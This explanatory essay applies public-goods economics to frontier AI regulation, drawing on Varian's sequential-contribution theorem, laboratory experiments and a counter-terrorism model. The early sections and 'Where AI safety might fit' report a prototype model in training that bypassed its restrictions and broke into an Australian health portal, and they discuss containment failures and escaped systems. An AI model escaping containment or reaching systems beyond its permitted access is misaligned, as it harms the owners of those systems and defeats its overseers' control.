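# Who regulates frontier AI first, and whether preventive safety measures get provided

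## What it means for a jurisdiction to regulate first

Frontier AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments place on the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Individual jurisdictions make these rules, not a world body. They include countries, unions of countries such as the European Union, and states within a federation, such as California. They act one after another, so later ones can see what earlier ones did before choosing. If later jurisdictions do less because another has already acted, the world may end up with less prevention than if all had chosen at once. If they instead match the first rule, a single early mover can raise standards far beyond its own borders.

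On 10 November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to report security breaches and accept independent evaluation of their models. He called the country "a first mover in this space", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but the thresholds are still to come, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

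Suppose the Australian parliament passes a strong version of this plan, under which no frontier model goes on sale until evaluators have tested whether it can break into computer networks on its own. The evaluators find a fault and the developer repairs it. The developer would probably not repair only the Australian copy, so customers in Brazil and New Zealand get the safer model too. People there who never use it also benefit, because it might otherwise have attacked their hospitals. Their governments, which have paid nothing, must now decide whether to require the same tests. A minister in New Zealand could reason that Australia is already dealing with the problem, or that a second law would cost little, since the tests exist and developers are used to them, and might catch what the first one missed. Both arguments are sensible, and much depends on which one governments act on.

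### Why a state acting alone does too little

The benefit to New Zealand is a spillover, meaning an effect on people outside the jurisdiction that makes the decision. Harm spills over as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it may fall in a country other than the one where the developer built or trained the system. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, bypassed its restrictions and broke into part of an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. The information was not sensitive personal data (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*), so the damage was small. But it came from an American company's training run, over which Australian law had little control.

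Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI governance initiative, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI. They argue that safety measures protect people beyond the jurisdiction that pays for them, so each government has a reason to free ride by letting others pay.

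This example uses invented numbers to show how large the shortfall can be. Two similar states, A and B, expect to use the same new model. Either can order testing before the model's release, which costs the state that orders it 15 a week. Testing protects both states equally, whichever one orders it, and each additional week of testing uncovers less.

| Week of testing | Damage averted in each state | Damage averted in both | Cost |
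| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40 | 80 | 15 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Third | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Fourth | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If A considers only its own losses, it orders two weeks, because a third would cost 15 and save it 10. For the two states together, the third week is worth its cost. Three weeks is therefore the efficient level, the amount of prevention that minimizes total cost and damage across all jurisdictions. Anything less is underprovision. The gap widens with more beneficiaries. If ten such states shared the protection and the benefit of each additional week kept halving, a fifth week would still save them 25 in total, but A would still stop after two.

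The example assumes equal stakes. A state with much more to lose may provide a good deal of protection whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for actors in that position. If A's losses were double those in the table, A would order the third week for its own benefit.

They also identify where the public-good label fits badly. Nobody can keep a lower risk of catastrophe to themselves, but the computing power and specialists needed to produce it are scarce, and governments can withhold testing tools from rivals. Governments may want to do so because work that makes a model easier to oversee can also make it more capable. A political objection is that treating safety as everybody's problem can take pressure off the few states and companies that build the systems.

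### Pre-emptive and defensive measures

So far "prevention" has meant testing before release, a pre-emptive measure that lowers the chance of a harm at its source and so protects other jurisdictions too. Containment during training is another pre-emptive measure, which isolates an unfinished system from outside networks. Containment failed in June, and a test just before release would have come too late for the Australian portal. Limits on development act earlier still. A government might cap the computing power of a training run, or require a risk assessment before a large run begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes such an assessment the first phase of domestic regulation.

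A defensive measure protects the jurisdiction that takes it and may push the risk elsewhere. A ban on using a particular model in domestic hospitals is defensive, because the model keeps running everywhere else. Hardening infrastructure is also defensive. Two weeks before Albanese's announcement, his defence minister, Richard Marles, urged Australians to update their computers and "harden their systems", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. A well-defended Australian network does not protect an Indonesian one, and an attacker who cannot breach the first may well try the second.

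Governments acting alone tend to do too little pre-emption because they ignore the safety it gives to others. They can also spend too much effort on defence because they ignore the attacks it diverts to others. This distinction comes from the economics of counter-terrorism. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) reports that a country that pre-empts first can even lower the total effort.

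Some measures protect both the state that adopts them and people elsewhere. One example is requiring laboratories to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Guarding them protects the state's own secrets and keeps a dangerous tool away from people who might use it anywhere. However, the requirement may also lead thieves to target a laboratory abroad with weaker security.

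Actual laws combine the two kinds. Among the six duties in the Australian plan, rapid notice of incidents to the Australian government mainly helps Australia, while security controls during development help everyone. Independent evaluation could be either kind. The announced duty is to allow it, with no requirement that it happen before release, and Piper Alderman lists its content among the open questions. If evaluators see a model only after it is on sale everywhere, other countries lose much of the protection.

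### Choosing at once and choosing in turn

In the benchmark case, simultaneous choice, each jurisdiction decides without seeing what the others decide. The outcome to look for is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no jurisdiction would gain by departing alone. In sequential choice, one jurisdiction, the leader, sets its rule first, knowing that others will respond, and a follower sets its own after seeing the leader's. The leader need not have the best technology, so "front-runner" and "laggard" are better words for technological position. Australia can lead on rules without being home to a front-running company. The United States is home to several, but in a June 2026 order its federal government only asked developers to give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And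 Cybersecurity* (2026).

A leader needs to know the follower's reaction curve, which gives the follower's best choice for each choice the leader might make. In the table above, B's best reply is two weeks of testing if A orders none, one week if A orders one, and none if A orders two. Because B orders less when A orders more, their choices are strategic substitutes, which gives the leader an incentive to do less. A does best by ordering no testing and leaving B to order two weeks. The total here is still two weeks, and only who orders them changes. However, the economist Hal Varian proved, for a broad class of such cases, that contributing in turn never yields a larger total than contributing simultaneously and can yield a smaller one.

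Now change one thing. Suppose developers will leave a state that tests for a state that does not (Blomquist and colleagues call this "regulatory flight"), so that a week of testing costs a state 45 as long as the other has no rule, and 15 once it has one. If A orders nothing, B orders nothing, since it would pay 45 to save 40. If A orders one week, B orders one as well. Over that range more from A means more from B, and the two efforts are strategic complements. States that choose at once can get stuck at zero, where neither gains by testing alone. A leader can get them out: A orders a week, B matches it, and A has paid 15 to avert damage of 60. (A has to pitch it right. If it orders two weeks, B has too little left to gain and drops out, and A's developers leave after all.)

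Defensive measures can be complements for a less happy reason. When A hardens its banks, attackers turn to B, and B hardens its own.

The same testing rule can therefore lead other jurisdictions to copy it or do nothing, depending on what it costs and who moves away. Their response also depends on how separate efforts combine. In the table the efforts add up, but Blomquist and colleagues describe two other patterns. In the first, the least careful jurisdiction determines the danger for everyone, as with a disease that needs only one place to start. A's care then does little good until B takes care too, which favours matching. In the second, one breakthrough would serve everybody, such as a reliable method of proving that a system will stay within limits, so B has a strong reason to wait for A to find it.

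Another reason to wait is that the first law produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to learn about risks whose nature is still uncertain, and predicts that its results will be useful to the federal government. A follower gets those results without having to go first. That may be a good reason to act later and better, or an excuse for not acting. Agreeing on a common rule in advance would avoid the guesswork, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists less experimentation as a drawback of international coordination, along with slow negotiations and some loss of sovereignty.

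### How to tell whether one jurisdiction followed another

Judging whether early regulation works requires knowing whether governments provide less prevention than the efficient level, whether a leader that serves its own interest can still set an efficient rule, and whether followers converge. Convergence, meaning that followers' rules come to resemble the leader's in scope, duties and enforcement, is the easiest of the three to observe but also the easiest to misinterpret.

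Jurisdiction B has followed jurisdiction A if B would have chosen differently had A not acted. Nobody can observe what B would have done in that case, so the claim has to rest on indirect evidence. Timing is the weakest kind. B must act after A, with enough time for its officials to have read A's rule, but that order could be a coincidence. Copied text is much better evidence, especially when the copied feature is arbitrary. Any legislature might think of requiring companies to report incidents quickly, but if Australia's drafters choose exactly the computing threshold in another jurisdiction's law, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

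The reasons legislators give in hearings and in the notes that accompany bills also help show whether a foreign law influenced them, though politicians may cite such a law for its prestige or keep quiet about it out of pride. Firms' conduct matters too, because developers may apply the first jurisdiction's tests worldwide before anyone else legislates. This is one form of the Brussels effect, named after the spread of EU rules abroad. A second law may then only write down what companies already do.

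Similar laws alone are weak evidence that one jurisdiction influenced another, because both may have been responding to the same event. The American order of June 2026 was a response to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Every government could see those models, so if two governments had written testing rules that month, the models would have been enough to explain the similarity.

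Judging by the dates, Australia could be a follower, despite what its prime minister says. SB 53 passed about a year before his announcement, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws. The other evidence points to more local causes. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese tied the plan to the OpenAI breach, which he said could not "be allowed to happen again". Each of the six duties reflects a recommendation that an Australian parliamentary committee had made in a letter four weeks earlier. The committee may itself have borrowed from abroad, and once there is a draft bill, its wording can be compared with that of foreign laws. For now the evidence favours a common event and domestic advice over imitation. The case for imitation is stronger for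 the American states. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". They are well informed, but the statutes and their drafting history are still needed to confirm the claim.

Free riding is harder to detect than copying, because a government that relaxes when a neighbour acts passes no law to compare with the neighbour's. The evidence would be a shelved bill, or a minister who says in public that other countries' tests are good enough. Occasionally a proposal itself provides for relying on other countries. The Australian committee suggested in its final report that laboratories training abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Australia would keep its requirement but let another country's evaluators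 do some of the work. Whether that avoids duplicated effort or reduces testing depends on whether Australia would otherwise have run its own tests.

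## Contributing to a public good in turn: Varian's result and its laboratory tests

The case against moving in turn rests on a theorem. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, compared people who contribute to a public good all at once with people who contribute one after another, and he published the final version in 1994. His contributors could be donors to a charity, or jurisdictions paying for pre-emptive measures. (Defensive measures need a different model.)

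### The model and the proof

Two jurisdictions each decide how much to spend on prevention. As in the earlier testing example, both benefit from the total, each pays only for its own contribution, and additional prevention brings less and less benefit. A jurisdiction's standalone contribution is the amount it would choose if the other contributed nothing.

The follower brings the total up to its own standalone contribution and adds nothing beyond that. The theorem then takes three steps.

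1. The follower gives less when the leader gives more, but never cuts back by more than the leader has added. So a larger contribution from the leader never lowers the total.
2. The leader gives no more than it would under simultaneous choice. Suppose it did give more. The follower would then give the same as under simultaneous choice, or less. But under simultaneous choice the leader could already have made this larger contribution, with the follower's contribution fixed, and it preferred not to. The larger contribution is no more attractive now that the follower may cut back.
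3. Since the leader gives no more, and a smaller contribution from the leader never raises the total, the total cannot be higher than under simultaneous choice.

Varian extends the result to contributors whose willingness to pay depends on their wealth. The follower then makes up only part of what the leader withholds, but even that gives the leader enough reason to contribute less.

The leader's advantage comes from commitment. Under simultaneous choice, a jurisdiction that values safety highly could threaten to spend nothing, but the other would have no reason to believe it, since the first would want to step in if safety were left too low. If the first jurisdiction moves first, it has already spent nothing when the other chooses, but this works only if it cannot add more later. *Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) points out that if early donors can give again, theory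 predicts the same total as under simultaneous choice. A government that passes no AI law this year can pass one next year, so delay alone is a weak commitment. A statute barring its own regulators from acting for ten years would be a much stronger one.

### An example with numbers

Let A and B be jurisdictions that value safety at 10 and 6. If the total is G, each gets its value times the natural logarithm of G, minus its own contribution:

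payoff = a ln G − g, with a = 10 for A and a = 6 for B.

An additional unit of prevention is worth a/G to a jurisdiction and costs 1, so each wants the total to reach its own a. Acting alone, one would therefore contribute 10 and the other 6. An additional unit is worth 16/G to the two together, so the efficient total is 16.

| Order | A gives | B gives | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
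| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| B first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| A first | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 22.7 |
| Efficient | 16 between them | | 16 | depends on the split | | 28.4 |

When both choose at once, A gives 10 and B gives nothing, because 10 is more than the 6 B would provide alone. If B moves first, the contributions are the same. The total falls only if A, which values safety more, moves first. If A gives 10, its payoff is 10 ln 10 − 10, or about 13.0. If it gives nothing, B provides 6 and A's payoff is 10 ln 6, or about 17.9. Giving something between 0 and 6 would gain A nothing, since B would reduce its own contribution by the same amount. So A gives nothing and the total is 6.

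How similar must the two jurisdictions be for this to happen? Call the leader's value a and the follower's b. The leader free rides if

a ln b > a ln a − a.

Dividing by a and rearranging gives ln(a/b) < 1, or a/b < e, where e is about 2.72. With a = 10 and b = 6, the ratio is 1.67, so A free rides. With a = 10 and b = 3, the ratio is 3.33, which is above e. A would get only 10 ln 3, or about 11.0, by leaving B to contribute, compared with about 13.0 from contributing 10 itself. A therefore gives 10 whatever the order, and the total stays at 10.

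Oddly, a follower that cares slightly more about safety can leave both with far less of it. If B's value is 3.6, A leads by giving 10, but if B's value rises to 3.7, A gives nothing and the total drops to 3.7. The exact cutoff depends on the logarithmic form, but the pattern is general. A leader contributes alone if it cares a great deal more than the follower, but if it cares only somewhat more, it gives nothing and leaves the follower to contribute.

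### Not knowing the follower, and paying to go first

The analysis so far assumes that the leader knows what the follower will do. Governments rarely know this about each other, and Varian found that uncertainty tends to make the leader give less. Another unit from the leader adds to the total only if the follower would not have brought the total to that level itself. Otherwise it replaces something the follower would have contributed. The leader therefore multiplies its benefit from another unit by the probability that the unit adds to the total.

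Suppose A thinks B's value is equally likely to be 1 or 12. A would give 10 if it knew the value was 1, and nothing if it knew the value was 12. Not knowing, A gives 5. If B's value is in fact 1, the total is 5, half of what A would have provided had it known.

Varian also asked who would pay more for the right to go first, and found that it is the contributor who cares less about the public good. In the example, A gains about 4.9 by moving first instead of second, whereas B gains about 9.1, because free riding on a jurisdiction that will provide 10 is worth more than free riding on one that will provide 6. B would therefore win an auction for the first move, and the total would stay at 10. In this model, "leading" means being seen to commit early, usually to nothing, which is far from what politicians mean when they announce that their country is leading on AI safety.

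### What people did in the laboratory

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) tested whether people behave this way in *What Makes an Allocation Fair*. They assigned 126 students at the University of Wisconsin to three two-player games, 42 to each. Each student kept the same role for 14 rounds but met changing, anonymous partners. A unit of the public good cost 10 cents. One player in each pair had a standalone contribution of 9 units, the other of 8. In the sequential game, the player with the higher standalone contribution went first. In theory, this player would give nothing and earn $1.14, while the other would give 8 units and earn $0.35.

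The average total contribution was 8.55 units when the players chose at the same time and 7.15 when they chose in turn. The difference was in the predicted direction but shrank, with totals of 7.16 and 6.55 in the last five rounds. The players also shared the cost much more evenly than predicted, with first movers giving 3.1 units on average and second movers 4.0. When a first mover gave nothing, the second mover also gave nothing 31 percent of the time, forgoing 35 cents to deny the first mover $1.14.

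Andreoni and colleagues concluded that there was "no support" for Varian's prediction. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka, 2018) nevertheless cites the experiment as confirming it. Both readings have some basis. The overall averages moved in the predicted direction, but first movers gave nothing in only about a quarter of the sequential games, while the model predicts that they always will. The design also made the effect hard to detect, since the predicted totals differed by only one unit.

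Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, therefore widened the gap. They had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play 15 rounds, again in changing anonymous pairs, with 32 students in each of six treatments. Each player had 17 tokens to divide between a private and a shared account. In three of the treatments, the standalone contributions were 15 and 6, so the predicted total was 6 tokens when the player with the higher value went first and 15 otherwise.

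| Experiment | Order | Efficient total | Predicted total | Observed total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreoni and colleagues | At once | 17 | 9 | 8.55 |
| Andreoni and colleagues | Higher value first | 17 | 8 | 7.15 |
| Gächter and colleagues | At once | about 23 | 15 | 14.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues | Lower value first | about 23 | 15 | 13.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues | Higher value first | about 23 | 6 | 10.2 |

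The total was significantly lower when the player with the higher value went first than under either of the other arrangements, and this time it stayed lower in the last five rounds, though there were only four independent groups of players per treatment. So the theorem's central prediction held in a fair test. Prevention was also well below the efficient total in every row, even when the players chose at the same time, so going in turn made an existing shortage worse.

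The leaders, however, did not profit from going first. Players with the higher value earned 1,203 points on average when they went first, against a predicted 1,340, and 1,293 when they went second. When players with the lower value led, the followers punished them in 49 percent of games by giving less than their own best reply. Across the sequential treatments with these values, most such punishment came after a first contribution of 0 to 2 tokens. Followers sometimes gave more than their best reply too, but with experience they did this less and punished more.

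The other three treatments lowered the smaller standalone contribution to 2, so theory predicted a total of 15 regardless of the order of moves. Totals averaged 14.3 and did not differ significantly between the orders. The prediction about who would contribute was close only when the player with the higher value led, and that player then contributed nearly everything. A follower can punish a leader who gives little by giving less, but a leader who gives a lot depends on the follower to reward it, and few followers did. Players with the higher value earned 1,164 points when they led and 1,321 when they followed.

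That result is discouraging for a jurisdiction with much more at stake than its neighbours. If it acts first and does a good deal, it can't count on them to reciprocate.

It is less certain that governments would punish a leader for doing nothing. The students gave up small sums of money to punish, but a government that withheld safety measures to punish another would leave its own citizens exposed, and voters might not see the point. If governments are less willing to retaliate than students, a leader who free-rides, as in Varian's model, may do better in politics than in the laboratory.

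The experimenters also assigned the order of contributions, which nobody does for governments. Gächter and colleagues doubt that the damaging order would arise without being assigned, since the leader gains nothing from it in practice. Itaya and colleagues let the players choose when to contribute. In their model, two players with similar incomes both want to lead, so they contribute at the same time. In their experiment, participants tended to lead when they were relatively poor and follow when they were relatively rich, which the model had not predicted. They also report earlier work by Nosenzo and Sefton in which players who dislike inequality may both delay contributing.

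### When a contribution is a signal

Outside the laboratory, early gifts often attract later ones. In an earlier draft of their paper, Gächter and colleagues review several field studies. In one, John List and David Lucking-Reiley asked for donations toward a fundraising goal and announced how much the campaign already had. Increasing the announced sum from 10 to 67 percent of the goal raised later contributions nearly sixfold. In another, Baptist churches in the Netherlands replaced closed collection bags with open baskets, which let people see what others had given, and offerings for causes outside the parish rose.

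Varian's model leaves out one likely reason because it assumes that contributors know what the public good is worth. Real donors often don't, and they may treat a large early gift from a knowledgeable person as evidence that the cause is a good one. The economist Benjamin Hermalin analysed this in 1998 as leading by example. In his model, a leader who knows the return to effort works hard in view of the others, who infer that the effort is worthwhile.

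An invented example shows how the signal can work. States A and B decide in turn whether to adopt a safety measure, and A goes first. Adopting the measure costs a state 15 units. Each adoption averts the same amount of damage in A as in B, and this amount is equally likely to be 0, 12 or 24 units. Only A knows which it is. Without a signal from A, B would expect its own adoption to avert 12 units of damage in B, which is less than the cost, so it would not adopt the measure.

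- If the true figure is 0, A does nothing.
- If it is 24, A adopts the measure for its own benefit.
- If it is 12, A would lose by acting alone. But B cannot tell 12 from 24, and the average of the two is 18, which is more than 15. B therefore follows when it sees A act. A pays 15 and averts 24 at home, 12 through its own measure and 12 through B's.

Leadership works because B does not know the figure. If both states had known that it was 12, B would not have followed and A would not have started.

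Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this idea in 2007. Leading by example raised contributions when only the leader knew the return. When everybody knew it, followers still tended to give more when the leader gave more, but Gächter and colleagues report that total contributions did not differ significantly from those under simultaneous choice. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, some donors did not know the quality of the public good, and donors could choose the order of giving. Most chose to contribute in sequence, according to Itaya and colleagues.

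Frontier AI seems a natural place for such signals because knowledge of the risks is so uneven. A government whose evaluators have examined an unreleased model knows things that most other governments do not. Those other governments could reasonably infer more from a strict rule in the United States, where several of the developers are based, than from the same rule in a country with no access to the models. They may also take inaction by a well-informed government as a sign that the danger is small. In either case, they would have to judge how much the choice reflects evidence and how much it reflects lobbying or an election.

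### Goods with a threshold

Some public goods, such as a bridge, are worth nothing until contributions reach a minimum. If nobody can profitably pay for the minimum alone, contributors who choose at the same time can again end up giving nothing. A leader can prevent this by giving enough that the follower gains from contributing the rest.

Bracha and colleagues tested this on students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played 14 rounds in pairs, with a random partner each round. Once a pair's total reached the threshold, each player earned 50 cents for every unit the pair had given. The cost of giving a unit rose from 40 cents for each of a player's first three to $1.10 for each one after the seventh.

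With a threshold of 8 units, pairs reached it 40 percent of the time when they chose simultaneously and 76 percent of the time when they chose in turn. Average earnings were about 27 percent higher when they chose in turn. Average contributions barely changed, but fewer were wasted on projects that failed. First movers also earned about $1 more per round than second movers, so moving first was an advantage here.

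With a threshold of 6, pairs succeeded more than 80 percent of the time whether or not they moved in turn, and they earned about 4 percent less when they did. The experimenters' explanation is that one player can contribute 6 units alone, so a player who is unsure of a partner may cover the whole threshold as insurance, and many did. An early mover therefore helps most when the threshold is too high for anyone to meet alone.

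The first mover also has to give enough to seem fair. With a threshold of 6, the first mover could give 1 unit and leave 5 for the follower, who would still profit by completing the project. Followers refused to complete it about 40 percent of the time. When the threshold was 8 and the first mover gave 2, they refused only about 20 percent of the time.

### The weakest link and the best shot

In the cases so far, contributions are added together. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studies the two other patterns introduced earlier, using computer security as his example. In a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts, just as a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. In a best-shot good, only the largest counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

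With a weakest link, each side wants to match the other, up to the level it would choose for itself. If they choose simultaneously, many outcomes are possible, including very poor ones in which each does little because the other does little. Moving in turn eliminates the poor outcomes, because the leader knows that the follower will match it and so goes as high as the less concerned side is willing to go. In this case, moving in turn is never worse than choosing simultaneously and may be much better.

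When a public good is best-shot, meaning that only the largest contribution counts, theory again predicts that the first mover will free-ride, and in the laboratory second movers usually accept this. The third game that Andreoni and colleagues ran was best-shot, with the same payoff table. In the last five rounds, 61 percent of games ended as theory predicts, with nothing from the first mover and 8 units from the second, compared with 17 percent when contributions added up. When the first mover gave nothing, the second mover also gave nothing only 11 percent of the time. One probable reason is that sharing the burden is wasteful in a best-shot game, so a first mover who gives nothing has a better excuse.

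The values of 10 and 6 from the earlier example can be used to compare the three kinds of good. For a weakest link, the number is the level that both jurisdictions meet.

| How contributions combine | At once | A first | B first | Efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They add up | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Weakest link | any level up to 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Best shot | 10 or 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

No order of moves reaches the efficient level for any of the three. A self-interested leader can get the outcome it likes best among those already possible under simultaneous choice, but in these examples it has no reason to count the other side's benefits. Varian's remedy was to let the contributors subsidize each other before they contribute. Followers match the leader's level only when the good depends on the weakest link, and then only up to the level the less concerned jurisdiction is willing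 to provide.

Varian also finds that the number of contributors affects a system's reliability when effort is harder for some of them than for others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort easy, which makes the system more reliable if efforts add up, but also someone who finds it hard, which makes the system less reliable if it depends on its weakest link.

### Where AI safety might fit

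Different measures probably belong to different categories. Pre-release testing looks additive if each jurisdiction's evaluators search for different faults and the developer fixes them all for every customer. If the evaluators all run much the same tests, it is closer to a best shot, since one thorough evaluation would serve everyone. A reliable method of keeping a system within limits would also be a best shot, provided developers everywhere adopted it.

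Containment during training looks more like a weakest-link problem. When an unfinished OpenAI model broke into the Australian health portal, good containment at other companies did not help Australia. There may also be thresholds. An evaluation institute needs enough specialists and computing power before it can find anything, and developers might change a model worldwide only once the jurisdictions demanding the change make up enough of their market.

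People disagree about the category largely because they disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks a single escaped system could cause a global catastrophe will see safety as a weakest-link good, and will worry most about the least careful jurisdiction able to train such a system. Someone who expects harm from many separate incidents, such as fraud and break-ins, will see safety efforts as additive, because each company that improves its containment reduces the damage even if others do not. The June breach is compatible with both views. It took only one failure, but the damage was small, and a second such failure would have added to it.

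A second disagreement is about whether fixes spread. If developers copy each other's safety methods quickly, one good method protects everyone and the case for a best shot is strong. If a method works on only one company's models, or makes a model more expensive to run, some developers will go without it, and the danger again depends on those developers.

The answer affects what a government should want from an early mover. If AI safety is an additive or best-shot good, a jurisdiction that cares somewhat more than the others may do harm by committing first, because it may commit to contributing nothing. If safety is a weakest-link good or has a high threshold, an early rule can lead others to contribute, but only if they are willing to match or complete it. The weakest-link view seems most plausible for containment and the security of model weights, where one lapse can release something that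 nobody can recall. Testing is harder to classify, because its type depends on how much evaluators in different countries duplicate each other's work.

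## Pre-emption and defence in counter-terrorism: the model of Sandler and Siqueira

Unlike the contributors in Varian's model, who can only help one another, countries that face the same terrorists can also do each other harm. Guarding an embassy well in one capital, for example, may divert attackers to another. In *Global terrorism*, Sandler and Siqueira (2006) compared pre-emption with defence and found that when one country moves first, the shortage of pre-emption tends to worsen and the inefficiency in defence tends to lessen.

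### Two countries and one threat

One terrorist group threatens countries A and B, and in any period it can attack only one of them. Each country has people and property at home and in the other country. A's cost has three parts:

A's cost = E(x) + p_A(x, y) · h(x) + p_B(x, y) · f(y)

Here x is A's effort, y is B's, and E is what A spends. The chances of an attack in A and in B are p_A and p_B. An attack in A causes damage h to A, which falls as A's effort rises. An attack in B causes damage f to A, because some of A's citizens and companies are there. This damage falls as B's effort rises. B's cost has the same form.

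The third part can be large. According to State Department figures cited in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003), terrorists attacked American interests 200 times in 2000 but carried out no transnational attacks on American soil.

Pre-emption and defence differ in what they do to p_A and p_B. Destroying a training camp or freezing the group's money lowers both. Guarding an airport lowers the chance of an attack at home and raises it in the other country, since the terrorists go for the easier target. (The 2006 paper calls defence "deterrence".)

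Countries acting alone therefore do too little pre-emption, but they can defend either too much or too little. Each ignores that its own defence leads to more attacks on its neighbour and also makes the neighbour's citizens safer while they are on its soil. Countries defend too much if only interests at home are at risk, and too little if they have a great deal at stake abroad.

### Why one reaction curve falls and the other rises

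A's reaction curve slopes upward if more effort by B makes another unit of A's effort more valuable to A, and downward if it makes that unit less valuable.

With pre-emption, the curve slopes downward. Once B has destroyed most of the group's camps, a raid by A prevents fewer attacks, so A carries out fewer raids.

With defence, the curve rises for two reasons, both visible in the cost function. When B hardens its targets, p_A goes up, so reducing the damage h matters more. The hardening also lowers f, so A worries less about diverting terrorists to B, where A's citizens are now safer. But B's defence also changes how strongly A's defence influences the terrorists' choice of target, weakening that influence if B is better guarded and strengthening it if A is. The curve's rise therefore depends on some assumptions. Sandler and Siqueira call these reasonable in their 2008 survey, but add that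 the curve can fall if a country's assets are equally vulnerable at home and abroad.

The effect of leadership follows from these slopes. A leader in pre-emption does less, as in Varian's theorem. A leader in defence expects the follower to match its effort and divert attackers back to it, which gives the leader a reason to defend less if there is already too much defence.

### A game with three choices

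The survey also has a simpler game, in which each country can pre-empt, defend or do nothing. Suppose pre-emption costs the country doing it 6 and brings each country a benefit of 4. Defence costs 3 and brings the defender a benefit of 5, but it diverts attacks to the neighbour, which loses 4. If A pre-empts while B defends, A gets 4 − 6 − 4 = −6 and B gets 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

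| | B pre-empts | B does nothing | B defends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pre-empts | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | −6, 6 |
| A does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A defends | 6, −6 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A and B each do best by defending, whatever the other does, so both defend and get −2 each. Their joint payoff of −4 is the lowest in the table. If both had pre-empted, it would have been 4.

Having the countries move in turn doesn't help. The follower defends even if the leader pre-empts or does nothing, so the leader defends too. Letting the countries combine both measures doesn't help either, because a country that adds pre-emption to defence loses 6 and gains only 4.

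### Leading in pre-emption

The three-way game leaves out how much each country does. For that, take an invented example in which the countries start with 30 units of risk and each unit of pre-emption removes one. Each country's cost is half the square of its own effort plus half the square of the risk that remains:

A's cost = x²/2 + (30 − x − y)²/2

A's best reply to B is x = (30 − y)/2, so A cuts its effort by half a unit for each unit that B adds.

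| Order | A's effort | B's effort | Total | A's cost | B's cost | Joint cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient | 12 | 12 | 24 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| At once | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A first | 6 | 12 | 18 | 90 | 144 | 234 |

When A and B choose at the same time, their total effort is already 4 units below the efficient level. If A can go first, cutting its effort by one unit would save it about 10. B would replace half of that unit, so the risk would rise by only half a unit, adding about 5 to A's damage. A keeps cutting until the saving no longer exceeds the added damage, which happens when its effort reaches 6. A's cost falls from 100 to 90, and B's rises to 144.

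In this model, the follower makes up only half of what the leader withholds, rather than all of it, as in the basic version of Varian's model, because each additional unit of effort costs the follower more than the one before.

A's cost of 90 as leader is the same as its cost if the two countries agreed to share the efficient effort equally. In this example, a country that is sure of going first therefore gains nothing from such an agreement, and the follower bears all the loss from not having one.

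### Leading when one country's effort encourages the other's

Now suppose that effort by one country makes the other want to do more. In the next example that happens through the term xy/4, and the spillover is a separate term whose sign can change. For a defensive measure that diverts attacks, B's effort hurts A:

A's cost = x²/2 − 7x − xy/4 + 7y

For a measure that protects both countries, B's effort helps A:

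A's cost = x²/2 − 7x − xy/4 − 7y

Luggage screening may be a case in which one airline's precautions are worth more if its partners are careful too. Sandler and Siqueira recall the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, which was in a bag transferred from a flight from Malta. Airlines do not screen such bags a second time, so they depend on their partners' screening.

A's best reply is x = 7 + y/4 in both versions, so efforts are the same when the players move simultaneously. A negative cost in the table is a net benefit.

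| Measure | Order | A's effort | B's effort | A's cost | B's cost | Joint cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverts attacks | At once | 9.33 | 9.33 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Diverts attacks | A first | 8 | 9 | 21 | 15.5 | 36.5 |
| Diverts attacks | Efficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
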